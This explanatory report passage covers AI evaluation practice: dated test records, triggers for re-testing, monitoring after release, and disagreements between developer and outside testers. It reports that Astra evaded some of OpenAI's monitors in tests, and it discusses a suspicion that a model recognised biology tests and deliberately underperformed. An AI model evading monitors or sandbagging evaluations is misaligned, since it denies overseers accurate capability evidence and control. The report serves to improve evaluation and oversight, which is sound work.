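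Faults often come to light months after a test. The commentary in SC Media recommends that testers keep a dated record of every run, with the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the permitted targets, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. A tester that finds a serious fault should notify every customer whose runs used the same setup, even if the fault appeared during someone else's test. Customers should also have the right to ask which of their old runs the fault affected. Without such records, the tester's logs may have expired, or nobody may know which runs used which configuration. Anthropic was able to review its old runs because it had kept records of them.

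A developer should also state when a passed evaluation stops being valid. The developer in the freight company example should repeat its test when it trains the model further, raises users' token budget, weakens a safeguard or gives the model new tools. Following Redwood Research, it should also repeat the test when outsiders publish a better scaffold, even if the model has not changed.

A developer can use tests of a different version to support a claim about the released model if the tested version was more capable. Mowshowitz reports that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. If a stronger version lacks a dangerous skill, the released version probably lacks it too, but readers need to know which version the testers used.

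Monitoring after release can provide evidence that no earlier test could, because it covers what real users attempt. OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra works with tools, and the monitoring system can stop a task that appears unauthorised. A developer could compare the monitoring records with its threat model and add any attack methods it had not considered. However, a lack of alerts would be weak evidence of safety, because Astra has evaded some of OpenAI's monitors in tests.

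Outside testers provide another check, particularly when their results differ from the developer's. On OpenAI's test of recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Irregular, an outside tester, found no improvement between the two models. In biology, some of OpenAI's tests showed a slight decline, while Sequitur Research, another outside tester, found large improvements.

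Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and deliberately underperformed. Different tasks or better elicitation could also explain the gap, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The testers could find out by exchanging tasks and scaffolds and retesting the same checkpoint.
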